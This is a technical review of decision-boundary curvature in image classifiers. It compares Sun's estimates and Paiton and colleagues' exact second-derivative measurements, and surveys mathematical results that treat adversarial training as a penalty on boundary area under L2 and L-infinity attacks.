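Most of Sun's estimates describe parts of the boundary outside the budgets used for adversarial training and measuring robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the nearest range starts at twice the usual L2 budget, and the usual L-infinity perturbations extend into that range but no farther. On ImageNet, changing every pixel value of a 224-by-224 image by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 6.1, about a fifth of the distance at which the measurements begin. Robust networks' boundaries are also farther from the source image, so two networks measured at the same distance may be at quite different stages of the attack.

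The units make estimates at different distances hard to compare. The formula places A at distance 1 from the source, so it gives the curvature multiplied by the length of the current perturbation. A boundary with a fixed radius of 2 would get an estimate of 0.75 at a distance of 1.5 and 2.75 at a distance of 5.5. An increase along a row of the table therefore need not mean that the boundary bends more. This relative curvature is still useful for designing an attack, because it determines how inaccurate a flat approximation is for the next step.

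To convert to ordinary curvature, one can divide each estimate by the middle of its distance range. This is rough, as it treats an average of logarithms as a single typical value:

| Standard network | Distance | Sun's estimate | Ordinary curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1–2 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5–6 | 4.2 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet | 30–40 | 25.5 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet | 70–80 | 31.2 | 0.42 |

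On ImageNet, Sun's figures rise slightly, but the ordinary curvature falls by about two fifths. In the nearest ranges, Sun's figure for ImageNet is 48 times the one for CIFAR-10, but the ordinary curvature is only about twice as high.

Comparisons between networks at the same distance are more reliable. Perturbations in the range from 1 to 2 differ in length by at most a factor of two, while the smallest ratio between the standard network and an adversarially trained one in that range is 2.7. The choice of units therefore cannot produce the overall difference between standard and adversarially trained networks.

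### Errors in the slice

Sun estimates the boundary normal from the labels of a few random perturbations, far fewer than the number of dimensions. To check this estimate, Sun made another using only perturbations inside the two-dimensional slice. The two estimates differed by 48.3 degrees when the attack started with ten queries per normal, and by 37.7 degrees when it started with forty. Once the slice is fixed, fitting the circle does not use the normal, so an error in the normal's direction within the slice does not directly affect the fit. Sun gives this as the reason for fitting a circle.

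An error that tilts the slice itself is more serious. A plane that misses the centre of a sphere cuts a smaller, more sharply curved circle than a plane through the centre. Meusnier's theorem extends this to any smooth surface. If the slice makes an angle φ with the true normal, the curve in it has $1/\cos\varphi$ times the curvature found in a slice that contains the normal and the same tangent direction, so a tilt of 60 degrees doubles the curvature.

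Sun's figures are consistent with this. For the standard CIFAR-10 network at distances between 1 and 2, the average logarithm of the curvature was 1.79 with ten initial queries, 1.64 with twenty, 1.51 with thirty and 1.49 with forty. Overall, curvature fell by about a quarter. A statistical test put the probability of differences this large arising by chance at 0.002.

Tilted slices could exaggerate the contrast between standard and robust networks. Rahmati and colleagues pointed out that the normal to a flatter boundary is easier to estimate from labels. Slices through a robust network should therefore be closer to the true normal and inflate the curvature less. This effect could explain a fair part of a ratio of three, but to explain ratios of ten or more it would have to be much stronger than the effect Sun found by varying the number of queries. Paiton and colleagues computed curvature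 from second derivatives and also found flatter boundaries after adversarial training, though the difference was smaller in random subspaces than in subspaces built from adversarial directions.

There is a larger inconsistency between the same experiment and the main table. For the standard network at distances of 1 to 2, the experiment gives averages between 1.49 and 1.79, while the main table gives −0.63. The curvatures differ by a factor of 8 to 11, and the revised version of the study keeps both sets of figures. Each of the higher averages comes from 300 estimates, so sampling error is far too small to explain the difference, and the number of queries has too weak an effect to explain it.

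Some difference in procedure evidently changed the curvature estimate for one network by more than the gap between the standard network and four of the seven robust CIFAR-10 networks. This makes the absolute values much harder to trust than the ranking in the main table, which could still be correct if Sun measured all the networks in the same way.

### Targeted and untargeted boundaries

The boundary in Sun's main tables is the edge of one chosen target class. RobustBench counts any wrong label as a successful attack, so robust accuracy depends on a different surface, the edge of the source's own class. Sun measured this untargeted boundary only in standard networks, using 50 pairs of pictures, and found it much flatter:

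| Network and distance | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0–1 | −1.66 | −2.38 |
| CIFAR-10, 1–2 | −0.63 | −1.77 |
| CIFAR-10, 3–4 | 1.17 | −0.82 |
| ImageNet, 0–10 | 2.23 | −0.67 |
| ImageNet, 30–40 | 3.24 | −0.89 |

In the last row, the targeted boundary is about 62 times as curved. The untargeted boundary of the standard ImageNet network is flatter there than the targeted boundary of any adversarially trained ImageNet network in the study.

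Much of this difference could arise even if every class score were linear. Each class would then occupy a convex region with flat sides. The corners of the target's region would point towards the source image. The source lies inside its own region, so that region's boundary would bend around it. Sun's method considers only circles that have the source outside, so it records a corner pointing towards the source as curvature, but an edge bending around the source as almost flat. ImageNet has a thousand classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, which allows many more corners on ImageNet and might be why the gap is so much wider there.

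Adversarial training could therefore lower Sun's estimates in two ways, by flattening the boundary between each pair of classes or by changing where several classes meet. The main tables do not separate these two effects or show how much the untargeted boundary flattens under either norm.

Untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label, are easier because they can cross into whichever class is closest. Sun notes that most attacks make faster progress in this setting despite the untargeted boundary's lower curvature, and concludes that estimated curvature "cannot be simply interpreted" as a sign of how well an attack will succeed.

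## Exact curvature of an L2-trained network's boundary

Sun's estimates could not distinguish a flatter boundary between two classes from a change in where several classes meet. In November 2026, Paiton and colleagues published curvature values that avoid this ambiguity. They computed them from second derivatives of the difference between two class scores, so a corner where a third class begins does not count as curvature. Full access to the networks also let them find the boundary and its normal directly instead of estimating them from labels.

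### Fifty perpendicular directions

An ordinary search for the nearest boundary point gives one perturbation per image. Paiton and colleagues wanted to know how many independent directions lead to a nearby boundary, so they repeated the search. Each run looks for a short perturbation δ that changes the predicted class, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{L(x+\delta)}+c\,\|\delta\| ,$$

where $L$ is the usual classification loss and a binary search sets the weight $c$. From the second run on, the new perturbation must also be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The search stopped after 50 directions.

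The optimiser keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1 during the search. Many earlier studies instead cut off values outside this range afterwards, which changes a perturbation's direction. When Paiton and colleagues checked two such methods on 100 MNIST images, no pair of supposedly perpendicular vectors was still exactly perpendicular.

If two classes met at a flat boundary, the search would find only one direction, the normal, because every direction perpendicular to it runs parallel to the boundary. Finding fifty therefore means that the boundary bends around the image or that several classes lie close to the image. Paiton and colleagues also measured the distance to the boundary along 100 random combinations of these directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions, which is evidence against adversarial examples being isolated points or lying on sharp spikes.

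### How far away the boundary is

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and two architectures, ResNet-50 and the much larger WideResNet-70-16. For each architecture there was an ordinary network and one adversarially trained with a budget of 0.5. The 100 test images, ten per class, were all ones that the networks classified correctly. These are the accuracies of the ResNet-50s when the attacker may use only the first or only the tenth direction:

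| L2 size | Ordinary, first | Ordinary, tenth | Robust, first | Robust, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

Each figure is the share of the 100 images that survived, multiplied by the network's accuracy on unaltered images. The 65.4%, for example, is 72% × 90.83%. The median distance to the nearest boundary was therefore between 0.1 and 0.25 for the ordinary network and between 0.5 and 1 for the robust one.

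These distances are upper bounds because the search can miss the nearest point, but the search does not seem to be a weak attack. Both ResNet-50s came from MadryLab's *robustness* software library, which lists 70.1% accuracy for the robust one at perturbation size 0.5 after 100 steps of projected gradient descent. Paiton and colleagues measured lower accuracy than the library lists at every size that both tested, although with 100 images a gap of 5 points could be chance.

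### Where the boundary is flatter

Paiton and colleagues computed all 3,071 principal curvatures at the boundary points in the first ten directions from each of 50 of the images, using networks with the smooth ELU activation in place of the ReLU. They also measured curvature within smaller sets of directions, some random and some from the adversarial search. These restricted curvatures are the eigenvalues of $QKQ^{\top}$, where $K$ is the matrix whose eigenvalues are the principal curvatures and the rows of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the chosen directions.

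The adversarially trained network had the flatter boundary of the two. Both its mean curvature and its individual principal curvatures were smaller. The individual curvatures matter because every boundary point in the study had both positive and negative ones, which can cancel in the mean. The difference between the networks was clearest in the adversarial directions and weaker in the random ones.

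Random directions usually reveal little of a boundary's curvature. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, computed principal curvatures near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two small, ordinarily trained networks and found that most were close to zero. The curvature in a random direction along the boundary is, on average, the mean of all the principal curvatures. If 30 of the 3,071 were equal to 5 and the rest were zero, that mean would be about 0.05, so adversarial training could lower it only slightly by flattening the boundary.

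Adversarial perturbations, however, align with strongly curved directions more than random perturbations do. Fawzi and colleagues identified 200 directions in which the boundary was strongly curved for many images at once. Projecting an adversarial perturbation onto those directions preserved 60% to 64% of its length, compared with 25% for a random vector.

Adversarial training also changed which classes lie near an image. For each class, Paiton and colleagues calculated the entropy of the wrong labels found in the 50 directions. Entropy is higher when the labels are more varied and more evenly spread. It rose for eight of the ten classes in the ResNet-50, from 1.56 to 1.97 for cats, and for six of the ten in the WideResNet. Adversarial training can therefore change both of the things that Sun's estimates combine.

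Changing the architecture had less effect than changing the training method. The two ordinary networks had similar boundary distances. Among the robust networks, the WideResNet's boundary was farther away, as its higher robust accuracy would suggest. A smaller curvature experiment on the WideResNets, with 10 images and eight directions each, showed much the same pattern as the ResNet-50s. But both architectures are residual networks, so the comparison is a limited test of how much architecture matters.

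### The curvature formulas in the literature

Paiton and colleagues call their formula "uniquely correct" and report large errors for earlier ones. The earlier formulas all start from the Hessian $H_F$ and a projection $P$, and they differ in how they scale the gradient:

| Matrix | Projection $P$ | Eigenvalues along the boundary | Eigenvalue along the normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $PH_FP/\lVert\nabla F\rVert_2$ | $I-nn^{\top}$ | Correct | 0 |
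| $PH_FP/\lVert\nabla F\rVert_2$ | $I-\nabla F\,\nabla F^{\top}$ | Correct | Wrong unless the gradient has length 1 |
| $PH_FP$ | $I-nn^{\top}$ | Multiplied by $\lVert\nabla F\rVert_2$ | 0 |

The top row gives the formula from *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), by Poole and colleagues. That formula's only error in the sphere test was the extra zero. The middle row gives the formula as Fawzi and colleagues print it. They may have meant the gradient to have length one in the projection, but they do not say so. Paiton and colleagues attribute the bottom row's formula to *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, though that work does not spell out its projection.

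In the sphere test, the middle formula produced average errors as high as 150,000. All nine errors that Paiton and colleagues report for it are what would result if only the eigenvalue along the normal were wrong. For a sphere of radius $R$ in $n$ dimensions, that wrong eigenvalue is $(1-4nR^2)^2/R$. The test therefore gives no reason to doubt the formula's curvatures along the boundary. The wrong eigenvalue does affect an average over all directions, which Fawzi and colleagues also used.

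Paiton and colleagues take a different route. Near a boundary point they solve $F=0$ for the last coordinate, which turns the boundary into the graph of a function, $x_n=g(x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$. They then compute the curvature of the graph from the derivatives of $g$. With subscripts for partial derivatives, differentiating $F=0$ once and then again gives

$$g_i=-\frac{F_i}{F_n},\qquad g_{ij}=-\frac{1}{F_n}\big(F_{ij}+F_{in}g_j+F_{jn}g_i+F_{nn}g_ig_j\big).$$

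The paper's equation 13 has $F_{jn}(g_i+g_j)$ in place of the two middle terms. This cannot be right in general, because $g_{ij}$ and $g_{ji}$ must be equal and the printed expression changes when $i$ and $j$ are swapped. For example, when the surface $x+z+yz=0$ is solved for $z$, the mixed derivative $g_{xy}$ at the origin is 1 in either order, but the printed expression gives 1 in one order and 0 in the other. The principal curvatures there are 0.5 and −0.5, but the printed expression would make both zero.

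The mistake has no effect, and the two formulas agree exactly, if one first rotates the axes so that the last one points along the normal. All the first derivatives of $F$ except $F_n$ are then zero, so every $g_i$ is zero and only $g_{ij}=-F_{ij}/F_n$ remains. Apart from the sign, this is the projected Hessian divided by the gradient's length, without the extra zero.

Paiton and colleagues suggest rotating the axes to avoid dividing by a very small $F_n$, but don't specify which rotation. Their sphere test could not have exposed the mistake, because all the mixed second derivatives of $\|x\|_2^2$ are zero. Their curvatures are exact if the code aligns the axis with the normal or uses the correct expression.

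### Bulging and wrapping

The sign of the curvature can also be misread. Paiton and colleagues write that positive curvature means the boundary is "bowing inward towards x", which could describe a boundary that bulges towards the image or one that wraps around it. They must mean wrapping, because they add that the nearest boundary point can have positive curvature only if its radius of curvature exceeds its distance from the image, and a boundary that bulges towards the image has no such limit.

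They state that the sign in the graph formula depends on the order of the two classes, but exchanging the classes only replaces $F$ with $-F$, which leaves $g$ unchanged. The sign instead depends on which way the last axis points, and it is as intended only if that axis always points away from the image.

If it does, the boundaries of ordinary networks bulge towards nearby images on average, and adversarial training reduces the bulge. Fawzi and colleagues describe the same tendency in their text, where they report negative average curvature near natural images. But one of their tables shows positive average curvature for 97% of the original images in one network and 94% in the other.

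The effect of flattening on robustness depends on which way the boundary curves. Where a boundary bulges towards an image, it curves away on every side of the nearest point. Flattening it without moving that point would bring the surrounding boundary closer to the image and let more perturbations of a given length succeed. If ordinary boundaries do bulge, the robust network must be more robust because its boundary is farther from the image, by enough to outweigh the effect of flattening.

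### Distance alone can flatten a boundary

Where the boundary curves toward the image, its curvature $\kappa$ at the nearest point cannot exceed $1/r$, where $r$ is the L2 distance to the image. This limit is lower for more distant boundaries. At a short distance $t$ to the side, the boundary departs from its tangent plane by about $\kappa t^2/2$. A sphere of radius $r$ around the image departs by about $t^2/(2r)$, and the boundary cannot curve more than the sphere because it would then come closer to the image than $r$.

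For the median image, this limit was between 4 and 10 in the ordinary network and between 1 and 2 in the robust one. Any method that moved the boundary that far away, with or without adversarial examples, would have had to remove the sharpest wrapping bends. Some of the association between robustness and flatness therefore follows from geometry alone. The limit also applies at the later boundary points, for bends perpendicular to the directions already found, because each of those points is the nearest one in the remaining space.

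Bulges have no such limit, but they also become flatter if the whole boundary expands. As *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* notes, scaling a curve up lowers its curvature by the same factor. If adversarial training scaled the region around an image up by a factor of five without changing its shape, every distance to the boundary would be five times as long and every curvature a fifth as high.

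Curvature times distance, $\kappa r$, would not change, so it is the fairer basis for comparing networks. At a sideways distance of $r$, the boundary departs from its tangent plane by about $\kappa r/2$ as a fraction of $r$. *Robustness of classifiers* uses the same product in a bound for attackers who can use only $m$ randomly chosen directions out of $d$. If $\kappa r$ is small compared with $m/d$, such an attacker needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the smallest unrestricted one, as with a flat boundary. Sun's estimates already take this form, as curvatures multiplied by the length of the perturbation.

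Paiton and colleagues plot curvature and distance separately and do not report the product. Their accuracies allow a rough illustration of how much the choice matters. Suppose that, in the plane of an image's first and tenth directions, the boundary is a circle that touches the tangent plane at the nearest point. If the boundary distances in those directions are $r_1$ and $r_{10}$, then

$$\kappa r_1=\frac{2}{1+(r_{10}/r_1)^2}.$$

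Interpolating between the sizes in the accuracy table gives approximate median distances, and these give the curvatures:

| | Ordinary | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, first direction | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Distance, tenth direction | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| Curvature κ | 5.2 | 0.57 |
| Curvature times distance | 0.58 | 0.48 |

The curvature falls by a factor of nine, but the product falls by only about a sixth. These figures are not measurements of the boundary. The tenth direction may lead to a different class from the first, in which case neither boundary has to bend. But the example shows that curvature can drop a lot while the shape changes very little.

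Other results suggest that adversarial training did more than expand the boundary. Paiton and colleagues also measured curvature where the boundary separates two unaltered test images. The distance to that part of the boundary depends mainly on how far apart the images are, which training cannot change. Adversarial training also flattened this part, but less than it flattened the boundary close to the images.

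They also divided the longest boundary distance within each subspace by the longest distance along its axes. Expansion alone would leave this ratio unchanged, but the ratio was lower for the robust network. A lower ratio is better evidence of a rounder boundary than of a flatter one, because a sphere centred on an image is equally far from it in every direction, whereas a cube has flat sides but more distant corners.

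Curvature was generally lower on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, as one would expect from the greater distance to the boundary. The ordinary MNIST network had 1.8% accuracy at an L2 perturbation size of 2, about what the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had at 0.25, so its boundary was roughly eight times as far away. The robust network's boundary was also farther away on MNIST, where its accuracy at size 2 was 69.0%, compared with 2.7% on CIFAR-10. But within the adversarial directions, that boundary was more curved on MNIST. Multiplying curvature by distance makes this difference larger, so distance alone does not determine curvature.

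MNIST pixels are mostly fully black or fully white, which made the search harder. For more than 95% of the images, the search found fewer than 30 directions. In the ordinary network's six-dimensional subspaces, 90% of the sampled directions met the boundary only outside the allowed pixel range. The MNIST curvatures may therefore describe only the thin parts of the boundary that an image can reach.

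### Networks trained in only one norm

The appendix of Paiton and colleagues gives the CIFAR-10 training budget as 0.5 but does not name the norm. It must be L2, because an L-infinity budget of 0.5 would let an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no network could learn to classify the results. The accuracies also point to L2, since the robust ResNet-50 classifies 90.83% of unaltered test images correctly, exactly the figure that MadryLab lists for its network trained at an L2 budget of 0.5. MadryLab's L-infinity network, trained at 8/255, has an accuracy of 87.03%.

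On CIFAR-10, the most exact curvature measurements therefore compare ordinary training only with L2 training. The appendix does not specify the norm or perturbation budget for the MNIST networks. All boundary distances are measured in L2, and the results cannot be converted into L-infinity distances because principal curvatures do not depend on which way a boundary faces.

A direct comparison with MadryLab's L-infinity network would be practical because it is also a ResNet-50, so the search for perpendicular directions could run on it unchanged. Computing its curvature exactly would require training a version with ELU activations. A fair comparison would have to use curvature times distance, because the two networks' boundaries may lie at different L2 distances from the images.

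## Adversarial training as a penalty on the area of the boundary

Paiton and colleagues found that L2 training flattens the boundary, and Sun's rougher estimates suggest that L-infinity training does too. A line of mathematical work offers an explanation. An attacker succeeds on inputs close to the boundary, so a classifier can lower its robust error (the share of inputs it gets wrong under attack) by having less boundary where the data are. The norm determines how much each piece of boundary contributes to this error.

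### Counting the inputs near the boundary

Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and let $A$ be the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to class 1. Let $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ be the densities of the two classes, scaled by how common each class is, so that $\rho=\rho_0+\rho_1$ is the density of all inputs. Without an attacker, the errors are the class-0 inputs inside $A$ and the class-1 inputs outside it. An attacker who can move each input by up to ε adds errors in two strips along the boundary, made up of the class-0 inputs outside $A$ but within ε of it and the class-1 inputs inside $A$ but within ε of the outside. Robust error equals ordinary error plus the probability of these two groups.

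Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, built on this decomposition to recast adversarial training as minimising ordinary error plus ε times a "nonlocal perimeter", which is the probability of the two strips divided by ε. The equivalence holds even when ε is not small, provided that training minimises the error rate itself over all sets $A$.

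For a small ε and a smooth boundary, the strips are thin and easy to measure. A perturbation of size ε moves an input at most $\varepsilon\|n\|_*$ perpendicular to the boundary, where $n$ is the boundary normal and $\|\cdot\|_*$ the dual norm, so each strip has that thickness. A patch of boundary with area $dS$ adds errors of $\varepsilon\|n\|_*\rho_0\,dS$ on one side and $\varepsilon\|n\|_*\rho_1\,dS$ on the other. Adding up the patches gives

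$$\text{robust error}\approx\text{ordinary error}+\varepsilon\int_{\partial A}\rho(x)\,\|n(x)\|_*\,dS .$$

Under L2, $\|n\|_*$ is 1 everywhere because the normal has length 1, so the penalty is the boundary's ordinary area weighted by the density of the data. Under L-infinity, $\|n\|_*$ is the L1 norm of the normal, which is also the factor that converts between L2 and L-infinity distance at a flat boundary. A patch whose normal is spread evenly over all $d$ pixel values counts $\sqrt d$ times as much as one whose normal lies along a single pixel value.

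Chambolle, Lisini and Lussardi (2012), in *A Remark on the Anisotropic Outer Minkowski content*, proved the geometric part of this formula for a uniform density. They thickened a set by ε times an arbitrary convex body, such as a cube, and showed that the volume grows at the expected rate whenever it does for a round ball. According to *Existence of Anisotropic Minkowski Content* (2025), if the set and its edge lie inside the domain, the formula holds either for every convex body or for none. The formula therefore covers the same boundaries under a different norm, with a different weight on each patch.

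*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (Bungert and Stinson, 2022) shows that as ε shrinks to zero, the optimal classifier under L2 attacks approaches a Bayes classifier, meaning one with the lowest possible ordinary error. If several classifiers tie for that error, the limit is one whose boundary has the smallest weighted area, provided that the boundary meets a smoothness condition.

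The analysis also allows densities that jump, and one example shows that area can then be misleading. The inputs lie on a line, and every threshold from −1 to 1 has an ordinary error of 25%. The limiting area is 3/16 at −1, where the density jumps, and 4/16 at the other thresholds. But a direct count of robust errors shows that the attack adds 5ε/16 at −1 and only 4ε/16 at thresholds in the middle. The boundary benefits from the smaller area only if it moves past the jump by ε, which adds more ordinary error than it saves. This problem doesn't arise with continuous densities.

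### A straight boundary at two angles

Suppose that the inputs are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1 and that their labels are coin flips. Every straight boundary through the centre then has an ordinary error of 50% and a length of 2. The density is $1/\pi$, so the penalty is $2\varepsilon/\pi$ times the weight. With ε = 0.05, the robust errors are:

| Angle of the boundary | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
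|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 53.2% | 53.2% |
| 45 degrees | 53.2% | 54.5% |

At 45 degrees the normal has two equal components of 0.71, so its L1 norm is 1.41 and the L-infinity strips are 41% thicker. The L2 strips have the same thickness at both angles. L-infinity training should therefore choose the boundary parallel to an axis, whereas L2 training is indifferent. (A classifier that gives every input the same label does better than any of these, with a robust error of 50%, because it has no boundary at all.)

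### How reducing area moves a boundary

In the L2 case, let a principal curvature $\kappa_i$ be positive where the boundary curves around $A$. If a small patch of boundary moves outwards by a distance $s$, it stretches by a factor of $1+s\kappa_i$ in each principal direction, so its area is multiplied by about $1+s\sum_i\kappa_i$. The sum $\sum_i\kappa_i$ is the mean curvature, although some authors divide it by the number of directions. Area falls fastest when each point moves inwards at a speed equal to the mean curvature there, which makes bumps shrink and dents fill in.

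Ordinary error limits this movement. García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, derived conditions that the optimal robust classifier must satisfy. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, give the condition for a smooth boundary under L2 attacks, with $n$ pointing out of $A$:

$$\rho_1(x-\varepsilon n)\prod_i(1-\varepsilon\kappa_i)=\rho_0(x+\varepsilon n)\prod_i(1+\varepsilon\kappa_i).$$

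Moving a patch of boundary also moves the far edges of the two strips, which lie at distance ε from the boundary, one inside $A$ and one outside. The products give the areas of those edges relative to the patch. At the optimum, a small move makes as many inputs newly vulnerable to attack at one edge as it protects at the other.

To first order in ε, the condition shows how far the boundary moves inwards from its position in the Bayes classifier:

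$$s\approx\frac{\varepsilon}{g}\Big(\rho\sum_i\kappa_i+\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial n}\Big),$$

where $g$ is the rate at which $\rho_1-\rho_0$ increases with distance inside $A$. The first term is the movement by mean curvature, and the second moves the boundary towards places with less data. Both movements are small where one class quickly gives way to the other, because $g$ is then large.

García Trillos and Murray used their conditions to track the boundary as ε grows. In more than one dimension, they obtained an equation of mean-curvature type. Their rigorous proof covers only one dimension. It shows that solving the equation with the Bayes classifier as the starting point gives the best robust classifier for small ε.

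Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, proved a result for higher dimensions by modifying the training procedure. They start from the Bayes classifier and train in rounds, each time using the previous classifier's labels. In each round, changing an input's label costs more the farther the input is from the previous boundary. As ε shrinks and the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/ε, the boundary's inward speed approaches

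$$\sum_i\kappa_i+\frac{\partial\log\rho}{\partial n}.$$

The proof assumes L2 attacks, a bounded convex domain, and differentiable densities whose sum stays between two positive limits. The Bayes boundary must also be smooth and lie inside the domain. The result holds only until the first singularity, such as when an isolated region of one class shrinks to nothing. Without the distance-dependent term, repeated rounds at a small ε would leave a smooth boundary where it started, so the flow doesn't describe ordinary adversarial training exactly.

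### Less area can mean more curvature

Morris and colleagues calculate the effect on curvature in a simple model where the difference between the class densities equals the distance from the Bayes boundary, and every piece of boundary has the same weight. If the Bayes boundary is a circle of radius 1, shrinking it by $s$ adds $\pi s^2$ to the ordinary error and reduces the penalty by $2\pi\varepsilon s$. The best choice is $s=\varepsilon$, which raises the circle's curvature from 1 to $1/(1-\varepsilon)$.

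In the same model, the penalty acts differently on ripples in a nearly straight boundary, dividing the height of a ripple with wavelength λ by about $1+\varepsilon(2\pi/\lambda)^2$. With ε = 0.01, a ripple of wavelength 1 keeps 72% of its height and one of wavelength 0.1 keeps only 2.5%. Their curvatures fall by the same factors. An area penalty therefore removes fine bends much more effectively than broad ones.

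In higher dimensions, the penalty also depends on the sum of the principal curvatures rather than their individual sizes. It does not flatten a saddle whose opposite curvatures cancel, so a lower area does not guarantee the smaller individual curvatures that Paiton and colleagues found after adversarial training.

### When the weight depends on direction

Under L-infinity, the weighted length of a curve in two dimensions is the total distance it travels horizontally plus the total it travels vertically. A straight diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and a staircase between the same points both have a weighted length of 2, however many steps the staircase has. Under L2, the diagonal is shorter than the staircase, at 1.41 compared with 2. The L-infinity penalty therefore removes bends only where the curve doubles back horizontally or vertically, so it doesn't straighten a staircase.

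For the circle in the model of Morris and colleagues, the L2 penalty shrinks the boundary evenly and keeps it round. The L-infinity penalty has no first-order effect on the slanted parts, but cutting a flat facet of depth $h$ across the top reduces the vertical distance along the boundary by $2h$. The cut adds about $0.75h^{5/2}$ of ordinary error, so the best depth is about $(1.06\,\varepsilon)^{2/3}$. With ε = 0.01, the top, bottom, left and right of the circle each acquire a flat facet about 0.6 wide and 0.05 deep, and the rest stays as curved as before. The L2 boundary moves by only 0.01 for the same ε.

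The effect of rounding a corner also depends on the norm. Under L2, rounding a right-angled corner always shortens the boundary. Under L-infinity, it leaves the length unchanged if the two sides are parallel to the axes, because the rounded path covers the same horizontal and vertical distances. If both sides are at 45 degrees to the axes, cutting the corner with a horizontal or vertical edge does shorten the boundary.

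### How far the boundary can move

Morris and colleagues proved limits on how far the optimal robust classifier can differ from the Bayes classifier under any norm. They measure the Hausdorff distance between the regions the two classifiers label class 1, which is the largest distance from a point in either region to the other region. Within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is at most a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if the Bayes boundary has no cusps, though it may have corners. The distance is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the boundary is also regular with respect to the attack norm.

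Regularity depends on the norm because it concerns how smoothly the most damaging perturbation direction varies along the boundary. Under L2, a boundary is regular if its normal turns at a limited rate, so a circle is regular and a square is not. Under L-infinity, an axis-aligned square is regular, but a circle is not, because the most damaging direction jumps from one corner of the L-infinity ball to another at the circle's top. The facets of depth $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ show that the stronger bound fails there.

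The proof compares the optimal classifier with a modified one that assigns a ball of inputs to the other class. If the optimal boundary were too far from the Bayes boundary, some choice of ball would give the modified classifier a lower robust error, contradicting the optimality of the original. The argument requires the densities to be continuous and their difference to grow at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary.

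Under L2, rounding a right-angled corner with an arc of radius $r$ shortens the boundary by $0.43r$ but adds ordinary error in proportion to $r^3$, so the best radius is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. In the simple model with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the tip of the corner moves back by about 0.11, eleven times as far as the edge of the circle moves.

An earlier bound by Morris and Murray is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$. For the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, that factor is 0.999, so shrinking the budget would barely tighten the bound. The new exponents don't depend on dimension, but the constants still do, and in the regular case the constant is typically proportional to $d$. The product $3072\times 8/255$ is about 96, whereas each pixel value can change by at most 1. Unless the rest of the constant is very small, the theorem gives no useful bound for an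 image classifier.

### Boundaries with many small pieces

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, asked how low robust error can be when the Bayes boundary may be very irregular. They consider L2 attacks and define the boundary susceptibility of a classifier as the probability that an input has both labels within distance ε. For every classifier and every ε, they proved that

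$$\tfrac12(E_0+B)\le E_\varepsilon\le E_0+B,$$

where $B$ is the boundary susceptibility, and $E_0$ and $E_\varepsilon$ are the amounts by which ordinary and robust error exceed the Bayes classifier's ordinary error. When the boundary is smooth and ε small, $B$ is about 2ε times the boundary's density-weighted area, but the inequality requires neither condition.

The worst-case cost of robustness depends on two numbers. One, β, measures how smoothly the probability of class 1 varies in its least smooth coordinate direction. The other, α, measures how rare ambiguous inputs are, since at most a share proportional to $t^\alpha$ may have a class-1 probability within $t$ of one half. If αβ is less than 1, the cost is proportional to

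$$\varepsilon^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)},$$

and if αβ is greater than 1, it is proportional to ε. At αβ = 1 it is also proportional to ε, except for an extra logarithmic factor when β is greater than 1.

A boundary of finite area would give the linear penalty. The fractional power arises because the probability of class 1 can cross one half many times, leaving many small islands of each class. Erasing an island of width $h$ adds ordinary error of order $h^{\beta+1}$, while keeping it leaves a susceptible strip of order ε around it. The best classifier therefore erases islands narrower than about $\varepsilon^{1/(\beta+1)}$. With β = 1 and ε = 0.01, it erases islands up to about 0.1 wide, ten times the perturbation budget. Adversarial training can therefore reduce area by removing whole pieces of the boundary as well as by smoothing what remains.

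Knowing the densities exactly does not remove this penalty. Learning from $N$ examples adds a second term, which depends on an average smoothness over all coordinates. A classifier that learns as fast as possible without an attacker may be too irregular for the best robust performance. In one example with a single input dimension, β = 1, α = 1/2 and $\varepsilon=N^{-1/2}$, the excess robust error of such a classifier falls as $N^{-1/3}$ instead of the optimal $N^{-3/8}$. Ignoring constants, its excess error with a million examples is about 1.8 times what the optimal rate would give.

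A simulation with 400 examples gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues chose how strongly to smooth the classifier by testing it on either attacked or unaltered validation data. As the attacks grew, boundary susceptibility rose sharply for the classifier chosen on unaltered data. It stayed much lower for the one chosen on attacked data, whose ordinary error rose only modestly. They left attacks in other norms to future work.

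### From the theory to trained networks

If adversarial training penalizes the area of the boundary, training under either norm should smooth fine bends near the data and remove small islands. L-infinity training should also turn the boundary so that its normal involves fewer pixels. These predictions fit the flatter boundaries that Sun and Paiton and colleagues measured, and the sparser gradients that Lunk and colleagues found after L-infinity but not L2 training.

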